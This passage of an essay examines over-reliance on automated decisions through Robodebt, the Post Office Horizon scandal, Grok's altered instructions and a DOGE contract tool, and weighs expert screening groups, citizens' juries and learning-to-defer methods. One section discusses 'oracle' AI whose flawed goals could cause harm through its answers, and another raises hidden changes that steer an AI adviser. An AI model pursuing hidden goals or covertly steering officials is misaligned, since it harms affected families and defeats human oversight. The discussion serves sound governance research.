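The two best-documented cases are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used simple arithmetic, and the British Post Office's Horizon system, which is accounting software. Neither involved modern AI. The cases show how people can exploit trust in a computer's output, but not how often people do so with AI.

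Robodebt was an automated scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual wages from tax records and divided them by 26 to get a fortnightly average. If the average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system inferred that they had under-reported. People who could not prove otherwise received a demand for repayment.

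Inferring fortnightly income from a yearly average is sound only for people with steady wages. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income during 13 fortnights on benefits. Her $13,000 in wages averages $500 a fortnight over the year, so she appears to have hidden $6,500. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight (an invented rule), the system will bill her 13 × $200 = $2,600 even though she owes nothing.

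The scheme's defaults made such errors hard to correct. The failures listed in the University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) include shifting the job of validating the calculations from staff to the people who received the bills, and leaving the compliance helpline number off the debt letter.

Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that in November 2014 lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that averaging did not comply with the legislation. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, still wanted to go ahead. In March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The proposal therefore looked like a routine improvement in compliance, but ministers were approving demands for money based on evidence that the law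 did not accept.

The New Daily's *Robodebt inquiry probes department role* (2022) reports that Scott Morrison, the minister who presented the proposal, later blamed departmental staff for the omission, although he had signed an earlier briefing that raised legal concerns. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues in the other department while they prepared the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison or three others.

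Staff also objected. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) says that Tenille Collins, an assistant director, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing. In January 2017 the head of the Department of Human Services told staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. Colleen Taylor, a frontline employee, wrote back that someone was misleading her, The Canberra Times reported. But staff who objected had to complain to the organisation running the scheme, and they could not stop the debts by refusing to process them, because the system could raise debts without human review.

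An outside check failed as well. After public criticism, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and concluded in April 2017 that the scheme was consistent with the law. The anti-corruption commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled that investigation. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and it did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial.

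Robodebt was therefore abuse in both senses. Officials removed human checks without thinking enough about the consequences, and some of them deceived the people meant to supervise the scheme. The deception explains only part of the failure. A government summary of the royal commission's report, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, also describes a rushed introduction, a push for savings, and remarkably little interest in whether the scheme was legal.

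The Robodebt case illustrates deference more than dependence on technology. The algorithm was so simple that its harms were entirely predictable, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Ministers and the Ombudsman relied mainly on what officials told them about the system, so they could have been misled about a paper procedure in the same way.

### The Post Office and Horizon

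The Post Office introduced Fujitsu's Horizon system in British branches from 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most of these branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often made them pay the difference, and in England and Wales it could prosecute them itself. About 1,000 subpostmasters faced wrongful prosecution, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. McGuire and Renaud (2023) found in *Harm, injustice and technology* that the convictions rested almost entirely on evidence generated by digital technology.

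The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, led by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025. Its *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the effect on people as "disastrous". Some had to repay small sums and others went to prison. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

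Investigators, prosecutors and courts all deferred to Horizon. For most of the period, English courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A subpostmaster could say the figures were wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence that might prove it.

Subpostmasters also had trouble finding out that others had the same problem. Suppose 12,000 branches submit accounts every month and Horizon creates a false shortfall in one account out of 10,000, or about 14 a year. Almost every branch would find the system reliable, and each of the 14 subpostmasters would look like an isolated case. Only an organisation that received all the complaints could see the pattern. The Post Office's chair, Nigel Railton, has admitted that it did not listen to postmasters. In 2019, after 555 of them sued together, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could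 cause shortfalls.

The inquiry found deception as well as excessive trust. According to the Morning Star's *Post Office Horizon scandal* (2025), Williams concluded that some senior people at the Post Office knew that the older version of Horizon had bugs, but "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". They exploited other people's deference to the system.

Subpostmasters also fit Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. They were responsible for the branch accounts but could not inspect the software. Fujitsu staff could alter those accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years.

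Dependence on Horizon probably made it harder for the Post Office to admit the system's faults. The Post Office needed Horizon to run its whole network, and admitting that the data was unreliable would have cast doubt on every prosecution and every branch's accounts. It was still using a version of Horizon when the inquiry reported in 2025.

### What has happened with AI so far

Someone who can edit a chatbot's instructions can easily change the advice that many people receive. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something else. Its developer, xAI, said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to its instructions. Users noticed almost immediately because the answers were so out of place. A change that made an AI benefits adviser slightly stricter in doubtful cases would be much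 harder to spot. The Grok incident doesn't show that the chatbot's answers changed anyone's decisions.

In June 2025 ProPublica reported that an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had built an AI tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". It processed only the opening part of each contract and estimated that more than a thousand were worth $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. The engineer said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow his code's output.

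The tool's instructions contained one engineer's answer to a policy question about which services veterans can do without. This looks like abuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense. There is less evidence of abuse in the everyday sense, because the contracts may have ended for other reasons, and ProPublica did not show that officials used the tool to disguise a choice they had already made.

Doctors expect to take the blame for AI's mistakes, but this is still mostly a fear. In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) describe simulated consultations in which British clinicians used mock AI tools and actors played the patients. Both groups thought the clinician would be liable whatever happened. The researchers warn that if companies simply add a clinician as the final check, they could turn clinicians into "liability sinks", who absorb liability for choices that other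 people made earlier. The study does not show how courts have divided the blame in real cases.

An AI adviser could also be used to talk officials into decisions, which would go further than relying on their inattention. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This is good evidence that an AI adviser can change what people think and do. But donors can give for any reason, while a benefits officer has to apply the law to a file and may have to defend the result on appeal, so the study doesn't show that AI could argue officials into wrongful decisions. It also doesn't show that any supplier has tried.

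The public record contains deliberate deception about older computer systems, a crude manipulation of a chatbot, and careless use of AI by a government. People also fear that a hidden change to an AI adviser could steer official decisions for years. No such case is publicly known, but few people would be in a position to report one that worked well.

### Whether people abuse their own discretion just as readily

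Officials abused their power long before computers. A benefits officer can refuse families she dislikes, take bribes or punish someone who complained, and she can invent a plausible reason each time. People also committed the abuses in Robodebt and Horizon, misleading the Ombudsman in the first case and bringing the prosecutions in the second. Automating decisions might even prevent some abuse, because software can apply the same rule to an officer's friend and a stranger.

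This objection is right about motives, but the two kinds of abuse differ in scale. If 5 of an office's 100 officers turn down families from a certain neighbourhood, about 5% of those families will be affected. A hidden setting can affect all of them at once and, as with any error in shared software, comparing officers' decisions won't reveal it. The Academy of the Humanities makes a similar point about Robodebt, that staff following the same procedure by hand could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly and perhaps in a way that was easier to challenge.

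Abuse also requires more people to cooperate when the work is done by hand. If officers had to calculate and sign every unlawful debt, each would have a chance to refuse. Many would probably obey, since officials have carried out unjust orders in large numbers throughout history. But a manager who needs a hundred officers runs a greater risk that someone will refuse or talk to a journalist than a manager who needs only two programmers.

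Prejudice is easier to detect in software than in a human officer, at least in principle. An auditor can change one fact in a copy of a file and see whether the software's decision changes, a test that would not work on an officer who knows she is being tested. Correcting one setting can also correct every later decision. Software's rules can be published, unlike an officer's prejudices. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make its business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and consider giving a body the power to audit automated decisions.

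Whether automated decisions are easier to abuse than human ones depends largely on who can inspect the system. Software may well be harder to abuse than the discretion of a hundred officers if its settings are open and independent testers check it regularly. But if only the supplier and a few managers can see how it works, they have more power over applicants than any single officer had, and are much less likely to be caught abusing it.

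## Letting a trained expert group decide which questions AI may answer

An *expert screening group* is a trained body that decides which questions staff may put to AI and on what conditions. It would not decide applications itself. Independent testers can find a bad setting in software that an office already uses. The screening group would act earlier, when the office decides what to ask the software. Most existing committees approve tools, not questions, so the proposal has to take its details from several places.

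### Who sits in the group and what it rules on

Proposals for hospital committees suggest who should sit on the expert group. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?*, an ethical and legal analysis of AI in healthcare, lists ethicists, AI engineers and developers, health professionals, patients, administrators and a lawyer. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-supported psychotherapy, sets a minimum of a clinician, an engineer, an expert in privacy or health law, a bioethicist and a patient or peer advocate. A benefits office could similarly include an experienced officer, an engineer, a statistician, a welfare lawyer and someone who has lived on benefits.

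Each member would start with only part of the necessary knowledge. A lawyer may never have watched a model fail, and an engineer may not know that the law excuses some late applications. They would all need training in how the system works, how it tends to fail and how people come to over-rely on it. A good exercise would be to decide a few hundred old files without AI and then compare their decisions with the AI's answers. Members who can predict which kinds of file the AI will get wrong are well placed to say which kinds it should handle.

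The group could rule on single questions, classes of question or whole AI systems. Ruling on single questions is impractical. If an office handles 100,000 applications a year and asks one question about each, experts who spend ten minutes on every question will need almost 17,000 hours, which is about ten people working full time. Approving a whole system is too coarse, because an officer can ask the same chatbot both whether a payslip is missing and whether the applicant seems honest. A ruling on a class, such as "does this file contain every document the law requires?", can cover thousands of files and still exclude the question about honesty.

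The group's ruling has to cover what the AI may include in its answer, as well as which questions it may answer. In Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), the Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene asks how people can delegate anything to an open-ended, flexible system "without delegating everything". An officer who asks a chatbot which documents are missing may also be told that the family's story seems inconsistent. The group could require software that displays only the list of missing documents.

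The group needs options between approving and refusing a class of question. *AEGIS*, a framework for monitoring medical AI that changes after its release, has four possible rulings: approve, approve with conditions, send for clinical review, or reject. The group must also be able to withdraw permission, because software and laws change. A sponsored article from the American Hospital Association (2026) describes a committee that re-evaluates each tool every year and after major upgrades, and requires the manager who owns the tool to report its results.

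If managers can ignore the expert group, it has formal authority but little effect on the result, like the officer whose name is on the refusal letter. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy (2024) argues that an organisation must empower its AI governance body to assess tools, and that the people who buy those tools must take its recommendations seriously.

### From Wiener to oracle AI

An expert group that decides which questions AI may answer would need a skill that Wiener described in 1964, though he never proposed such a group. When U.S. News & World Report asked him whether people were using computers intelligently, he said that they were in 10% of cases, but gave no source for the figure. He explained that it "takes intelligence to know what to give to the machine", and that in many cases people used the machine to buy intelligence that wasn't there. His examples of good uses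 were bookkeeping and selling tickets, where people had already worked out the plan of computation. He thought computers were extremely good with well-presented data and much worse than people with data that "haven't yet jelled". AI handles messy data far better now than it did then, so more questions are suitable for it, but someone still has to decide which ones.

Researchers who worry about much more powerful AI have also considered controlling the questions. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's *Thinking inside the box* (2012) examines an "oracle" AI, which only answers questions. People act on the answers, so an oracle with flawed goals could still do harm through them. The three researchers concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

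It therefore matters who asks the questions and what they ask. In *Re: Passive AI*, a mailing list post, Bostrom argued that a wise asker could use an oracle to make later steps safer, while an unwise one might ask dangerous questions. He didn't think this counted against oracles, because he presumed that the unwise askers would otherwise build an unsafe AI directly. He also wrote that it might be easier to persuade people to ask a few wise questions first than to persuade them to build a friendly AI that transforms the world.

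Benefits software poses a far smaller risk than an oracle, and it can do harm without having goals of its own. But software that only recommends resembles an oracle in that it affects families only through the officers who follow it. Controlling the questions works if people can recognise a dangerous one beforehand, which they might not be able to do with an oracle much more capable than they are. But a group of experienced people can probably foresee most of what could go wrong when software looks for missing payslips.

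### What makes a question suitable

The table applies five criteria to three questions that a benefits office might put to an AI.

| Criterion | Which files lack a document? | Should the office refuse this claimant? | What should the benefit rules be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone check the answer? | Yes, usually within minutes | Partly, by reading the file and making enquiries | No, though people can check some of the forecasts behind it |
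| Can the office undo the decision? | Yes, with a letter or a phone call | Only in part, since back pay doesn't reverse an eviction | Only through new legislation |
| Does the answer turn on values? | Hardly, once the law lists the documents | Sometimes, as when an officer may excuse a missed deadline | Yes |
| Who bears an error? | Mostly the office, though some families wait longer | The family, or taxpayers if the office pays wrongly | All claimants and taxpayers |
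| Will people keep the skill? | Perhaps not, but they can easily relearn it | Only if they go on deciding cases | Only if they go on debating the rules |

The group can approve even the document check only if staff also read some of the files the software marks as complete. Staff can quickly confirm that a document is missing when the software flags it, but they won't discover the gaps it overlooks without reading those files.

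The group will find it harder to decide what part the software may play in refusing a claimant. It could let the software set out the relevant facts, each with a link to the original document, but not recommend an answer. It could also let the software recommend grants but never refusals, so that more of its mistakes would cost the treasury money and fewer would leave a family unable to pay its rent. But officers would soon learn that a file without a recommendation is one the software would refuse. If tests on the office's own files show that officers make the results worse, the group may have to choose between fewer errors and a human decision, unless the law already requires human oversight.

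The group should not let an AI answer questions about what the rules ought to be, but it can approve factual questions that help people decide, such as how many families would lose money under a new income limit. Wiener wanted armies to use computers in much the same way.

The criteria have different effects, so they don't add up to a single score. If a question depends on values, no amount of checking makes the AI's answer final, and Weizenbaum would have excluded some questions on moral grounds however well a computer answered them. The other criteria mostly affect how much checking a use needs. An answer that nobody can check at the time, such as an AI's finding of disease that no doctor can see, may still be acceptable if the hospital follows the patients to learn how often the AI was right.

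Before applying these criteria, the group has to know whether the AI does the task well. The University of Glasgow's *How to be an Astute User of Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for policymakers, lists eight questions, most of them about reliability, such as whether earlier data can predict the answer, whether the training data suit the problem, and whether anyone has measured the rates of false positives and negatives. By this standard, images of tumours are a good fit because experts have already classified very large numbers of them, the question is clear, and new images will probably resemble old ones. Decisions about life support, child custody and probation are poor fits because there are fewer cases to learn from and many more factors to consider.

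Software that accurately decided which claimants to refuse might do well on nearly all eight questions. The group would still have to ask whether officers could catch its remaining errors, and whether they still could after using it for five years.

Medical research gives some support to choosing AI's tasks by how easily people can check the results. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* considers AI ready for supervised tasks such as writing practice questions, where the stakes are usually low and teachers can easily review the output. A systematic review, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Hospital Quality Management*, found the strongest evidence for using AI in structured, repetitive tasks that people can audit. That may be partly because such tasks are the easiest to study.

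### Hospital committees

Hospitals have a lot of experience with screening AI, because most of them now use it. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of 2,203 American hospitals surveyed reported using AI in 2025. Another 2025 survey, cited in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, found that 84% of American health systems had some form of AI steering committee. Only 10% kept an automated inventory of the AI running in their clinics, so a committee may be unable to withdraw permission for a tool because it doesn't know the tool is in use.

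These committees mostly make decisions about AI tools. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes the committee at UW Health in Wisconsin. It oversees models that affect care, including those that predict how long patients will stay in the hospital, but not a model that predicts whether patients will pay their bills. The committee expects staff to test each model on the hospital's own data, even if an outside supplier built it.

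The medical-records company Epic made a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and its results show why such tests matter. When researchers tested the model on outside data, it scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* notes was far below the advertised performance. The paper also reports that among 2,425 American hospitals using predictive models, only 61% tested accuracy locally and 44% tested for bias. A later federal survey by ASTP/ONC, the government's health IT office, found that most hospitals evaluated some of their models, but fewer evaluated most or all of them.

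Hospitals also differ in how much power they give the committee. At Michigan Medicine, a tool is endorsed only if every voting member present approves, so any one of them can block it. At Kaiser Permanente (2026), an accountable leader makes the final decision after the review. This makes it clearer who answers for the tool, but it lets the leader overrule the reviewers.

There is little evidence that any of this improves care. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review, found 19 governance frameworks, but only six of the documents came from primary studies. One of the few measurements comes from *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System*, a study of Romanian nurses who used an AI system that warns of deteriorating patients. On wards with no governance supports, 22% of nurses used the system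 according to procedure, compared with 83% on wards with all four. After adjustment for other differences, each extra support raised the odds of following the procedure by an estimated 32%, but the confidence interval ran from a 23% decrease to a 124% increase, so the supports may have had no effect. Even if they did help nurses follow the procedure, a nurse can follow it and still make a poor decision about a patient.

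### Judges, agencies and ethics committees

The senior judiciary of England and Wales comes closer to deciding which questions AI may answer. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says AI may be useful for summarising long texts, suggesting topics for presentations and handling emails. It does not recommend AI for legal analysis, or for legal research that looks for new information the judge can't verify independently. Judges must check anything they get from an AI before relying on it, and must read the underlying documents themselves.

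The advice on research lets a judge use AI as a reminder of material that she would recognise as correct. The same question can therefore suit a judge with 20 years of experience but not a newcomer, who can't tell a real case from an invented one. A screening group might likewise let experienced officers ask questions that recruits may not, though this works only as long as the office keeps producing experienced officers.

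The guidance is advice, however, and nobody has to approve a judge's question in advance. It also offers no evidence about whether judges follow it or whether it improves their decisions.

American federal agencies have AI governance boards. Under the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 guidance, an agency's deputy head usually leads its board, whose members are senior officials from areas such as law, data and budgeting. The boards coordinate how an agency uses AI, so they deal more with whole uses than with the individual questions AI may answer. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required safeguards, unless its chief AI officer waives the missing ones and gives written reasons. Agencies also publish inventories of their AI, but these don't show whether a board has prevented any bad decisions.

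Research ethics committees are an older model with stronger powers. In the United States, such a committee has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. Members can't take part in reviewing a study in which they have a conflicting interest. The committee can approve a study, require changes, reject it or stop it later, and these are nearly all the powers a group screening questions for AI would need.

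*When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* proposes that these committees approve experimental and innovative uses of medical AI. In its example, a chatbot called Consent-GPT takes patients through the consent process before an operation. At first, the surgeon would review every patient's consent. Later, staff might review only the conversations that the chatbot, a clinician or the patient had flagged as difficult. A comparative study would then test whether the process was at least as good as the usual one.

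A weakness of this approach is that a committee's requirements depend on how it classifies the project. The hospital in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* could introduce a language-model tool without a formal clinical trial protocol because its ethics committee had classified the project as a practice study. Going without one may have been reasonable for an optional tool.

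Under American rules, ethics committees are also not supposed to count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. With AI, those effects may be the main concern. *Defining ethical standards for the application of digital tools* notes that many ethical worries about algorithms concern their impact on society, and suggests an extra review after a study ends. A screening group would likewise need to revisit its decisions, since deskilling and dependence appear only after months or years of use.

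### Rule by experts and capture by suppliers

An unelected group that decides what other people may ask has considerable power. The AI & Democracy Foundation's *AI is a complex, technical policy area. Shouldn't experts make the decisions?* (2026) addresses a similar worry by distinguishing questions about values and politics, which randomly selected citizens can focus on in their deliberations, from technical questions, which mostly fall outside their task. The foundation admits that nobody can completely separate the two, because most decisions about large AI systems affect who benefits and who bears the burdens.

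The screening group would meet this difficulty whenever it asked whether a question depends on values. Statisticians might consider a fraud score purely technical, but a family investigated because of it probably would not. If the experts alone make that judgment, they can keep a contested question for themselves by calling it technical. The group should therefore publish its rulings with reasons and let staff and claimants appeal against them. It could also let any single member, including the one who has lived on benefits, refer a question to elected politicians.

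Removing the expert group wouldn't necessarily give staff more freedom, because the people who buy the software would then effectively decide which questions it answers. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, respondents recognised that health professionals can't personally assess every AI they use, and wanted an authoritative body to approve each one first.

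Suppliers can influence experts because they know most about their own products. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from an American surgeons' society, says hospital committees should make sure that developers provide manuals, training and safety guidelines. This is sensible, but members who learn about a product only from its maker will tend to judge it as the maker does. They may also get less information in future, because a US federal rule proposed in December 2025 would, according to *The VIBE-HI framework*, stop requiring "model cards", which describe how a model works, for certified decision-support software.

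Conflict-of-interest rules like those of ethics committees would help. For example, a developer could answer the group's questions but not vote. Local testing is even better protection, because a supplier can't explain away a poor result on the office's own files. But testing costs money, and *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that well-resourced hospitals do much more of it than rural ones and those serving deprived areas. Small offices would probably have to share testers and accept that results from one town may not hold exactly in another.

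### Delay and unsanctioned use

Screening takes time, and a group with too few staff will build up a backlog. If it receives 30 proposals a month and decides on 20, it will have 120 waiting after a year, which is six months' work. A press release from the health-technology company Elion, which is weak evidence, reports that prominent American health systems receive almost three AI proposals for every two their committees decide on, and that more than 75% rely on two or fewer full-time staff to run the programme.

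Delay can also harm applicants. Suppose AI advice raised officers' correct decisions from 800 to 882 per 1,000, the gain implied by the dermatology doctors' rates. An office with 100,000 applications a year would then make about 4,100 more mistakes if it waited six months to use the software. If the software turned out to be worse than its supplier claimed, the same delay might prevent thousands of mistakes. The group can't know which is true without a test, so it should run one early on a small share of files instead of debating the proposal for months.

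The committee in the American Hospital Association's article has a fast track for administrative tools that don't affect diagnosis or other decisions about patient care. This saves time for harder cases, but a tool labelled "administrative" can still do serious harm. Robodebt looked like a routine improvement in compliance when ministers approved it. A group should therefore choose the track based on how a wrong answer would affect a family.

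If approval is slow, staff may use a chatbot on their phones instead. Even in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, a quarter or more of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. New tools have also become easier to build. *The VIBE-HI framework* reports that in March 2026 Epic announced a platform that lets any health system employee set up AI agents without writing code. In a 2025 survey it cites, only 29% of 650 hospital leaders said they had enforced policies for recording which AI they used and where it came from.

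Offering a good alternative probably works better than a ban alone. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced in April that judges could use a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices. Having this tool gives them less reason to put case details into a public chatbot, but it may not discourage them from asking unsuitable questions.

Rules about questions are harder to enforce than rules about tools. An office can block a website, but once it approves a chatbot, it can find out what officers ask only by reading the logs. Checking a random sample would show whether officers follow the rules, but would reduce their privacy somewhat. Narrow software avoids most of this problem, since a program that only lists missing documents won't produce an opinion on anyone's honesty.

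### When the experts themselves over-rely

The screeners are fallible too. After approving 50 tools without an accident, they may read the next proposal less carefully. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* warns that experts may share methodological biases, overlook errors or approve familiar but unsuitable approaches, and argues that organisations should evaluate the oversight as well as the AI. For instance, a manager could occasionally slip in a proposal with a known serious flaw to see whether the group finds it. Members could also record the error rate they expect from each approved use, so the office can later compare it with the actual rate.

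Inertia can also keep a prohibition in place for too long. The judiciary's first guidance, from December 2023, described AI as "not recommended" for legal research, according to IBTimes UK's *Judges In England And Wales Are Issued Official Guidance On AI*. The October 2025 version still does, although the models had improved a great deal in between. Judges may well be right to keep the warning, because its main reason is that they can't verify what they don't already know, and a better model doesn't change that. But the guidance also includes a claim about ability, that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning", which can go out of date before anyone rewrites it.

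Putting an expiry date on each decision would help with both problems. If a permission lapses after a year unless the group renews it, a use that the group neglects to review will end rather than continue. Refusals should expire too, or at least come up for review again. The group would need enough staff to handle the renewals, or it would approve them in batches without reading them.

### Citizens' juries

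Randomly chosen members of the public could set the limits instead of experts. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) describes a jury that considered when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. A recruitment agency wrote to 6,000 randomly selected households, received 109 eligible replies and chose 30 people who roughly reflected the population. It excluded anyone who worked in a clinical job or was directly involved in developing AI. Over 18 days in 2023, the jurors read background material, questioned four experts online and then met for three days in Sydney.

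The jurors wrote 15 recommendations, each of which needed the support of at least 24 jurors, and all but two were unanimous. They called access to AI in healthcare a universal right. They wanted approved systems to perform at least as well as current practice, and health workers to be trained before using them. Their most basic demand was a national charter, managed by an independent decision-making body that represents all stakeholders and whose chair has no ties to the health system or investors. After studying the matter, these ordinary people asked for something like a screening group, though with broader membership than most experts would choose.

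The jury also shows that experts remain influential when citizens decide. The four experts who briefed the jurors co-wrote the paper, and the researchers chose the four case studies. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that jurors might have judged differently with other cases, and that people who reply to such an invitation may be unusually civic-minded. Most of the evidence the jurors heard was about diagnosis and screening, but their recommendations went well beyond those subjects.

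A jury is best suited to questions that turn on values. In 2019, two British juries of 18 people each considered whether AI systems should explain their answers even if this made them less accurate. The jurors preferred accuracy only in the health scenarios. Experts can measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring explanations, but that measurement doesn't settle whether patients should accept the loss. A jury could also say how many wrongful payments are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal. A jury would be a slow and expensive way to decide whether a new version of a program still reads payslips correctly.

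### Lists fixed by legislators

Legislators can also set the limits directly. California bans AI from denying medical care, and the EU AI Act bans certain uses, such as some kinds of social scoring. These laws have a democratic mandate that an expert group lacks. Managers can't waive them to save time, and they also apply to hospitals that would never have set up an expert group.

But legislators have to write rules for thousands of organisations, and they revise them slowly. English and Welsh judges replaced their April 2025 guidance after about six months. *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2025) cites this as a sign of how quickly AI is developing. Few parliaments could revise their rules that often. A fixed list is therefore better suited to moral limits, such as a rule that a person must decide every refusal, than to limits that reflect the mistakes of today's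 software.

### Learning to defer

In *learning to defer*, a term that David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced in 2018, an algorithm decides case by case whether the AI or a person should answer. Older systems handed a case over when the AI was unsure. That isn't ideal, because the person may be even less likely to get it right, and the AI may be confident when it is wrong. A system that learns to defer estimates both chances from past cases. If *m* is the AI's chance of being right in a particular case, *h* is the officer's, and *c* is the cost of the officer's time on the same scale, the system sends the case to the officer when:

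*h* − *m* > *c*

Suppose 100 of the invented office's 1,000 applications come from people with two employers. The AI gets 60 of these right and the officer gets 85. Of the other 900, the AI gets 840 right and the officer gets 715. If the algorithm sends the officer only the 100 applications from people with two employers and leaves the rest to the AI, the office gets 840 + 85 = 925 cases right, compared with 900 for the AI alone and 800 for the officer alone. The officer also has far more time for each file because she reviews only 100 of them.

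Tests on old data suggest the method can work. In 2023, researchers from Google DeepMind and other institutions described CoDoC, a system that learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a scan and when to ask a clinician. On past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual reading by two clinicians, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Results might differ in everyday hospital use, because clinicians who see only the hard cases may come to read them differently.

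The algorithm needs past cases with known correct answers and with decisions that people made without AI. A benefits office that has used AI for years may have no such cases left. The algorithm's estimates also go out of date when officers lose practice or the law changes. And if the AI is confidently wrong about a new kind of applicant, the system may not send those files to the only person who would have noticed the error.

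Learning to defer also can't replace the screening group, because it can estimate who is more likely to be right but not whether an office should ask the question at all. Nobody could train it on what the benefit rules should be, since there is no set of correct answers to learn from. Even in ordinary cases, someone has to choose *c* and the weight of each kind of error. But within a class of question that the group has approved, it could do the case-by-case sorting that would otherwise take ten full-time experts.

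## Ways of keeping people engaged in the decision

An algorithm that sends the officer the files she is most likely to get right can't make her read them. Designers and managers can encourage her to do so in several ways. Nearly all of these take time, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. Doctors and pilots used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose before anyone applied the idea to AI. In one version for AI, the software hides its advice until the person has recorded their own answer.

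Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of presenting an AI's answer in an experiment with 199 online participants. For each pictured meal, participants tried to pick the ingredient that added the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI named the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. In one version, participants gave a first answer before seeing the AI's. In another, they saw the AI's answer only if they asked for it, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. For comparison, participants also worked without AI or saw its answer and an explanation immediately. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

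| | No AI | Answer and explanation immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed from 64% to 48%. They still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI, and forcing didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, it lowered accuracy from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people seem to have rejected more of the AI's advice in general, including some that was correct. The three versions performed about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that asking people to answer first works better than making them wait briefly.

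Forcing mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort (those with a high "need for cognition"). Among them, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute despite wrong advice rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites another experiment, in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing measures did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

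A proper first answer takes as long as deciding without AI. In the benefits office, that is 15 minutes per file instead of 5, so requiring one for every file eliminates the time the AI was supposed to save. However, it also gives the office the records it needs to calculate *s* and *r*.

### Explanations that people can check

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task, according to the summary in *AI Watchdog*. If software tells an officer only that a household's income is too high, she has to find the payslips and add them up to check. She might be able to check in a minute if the software links to the one payslip that puts the household over the limit.

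Some designers leave out part of the explanation so people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two tests of this, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but *AI Watchdog* reports that showing the complete solution worked even better. That fits Vasconcelos's finding, since a complete path is easy to check by adding up its parts.

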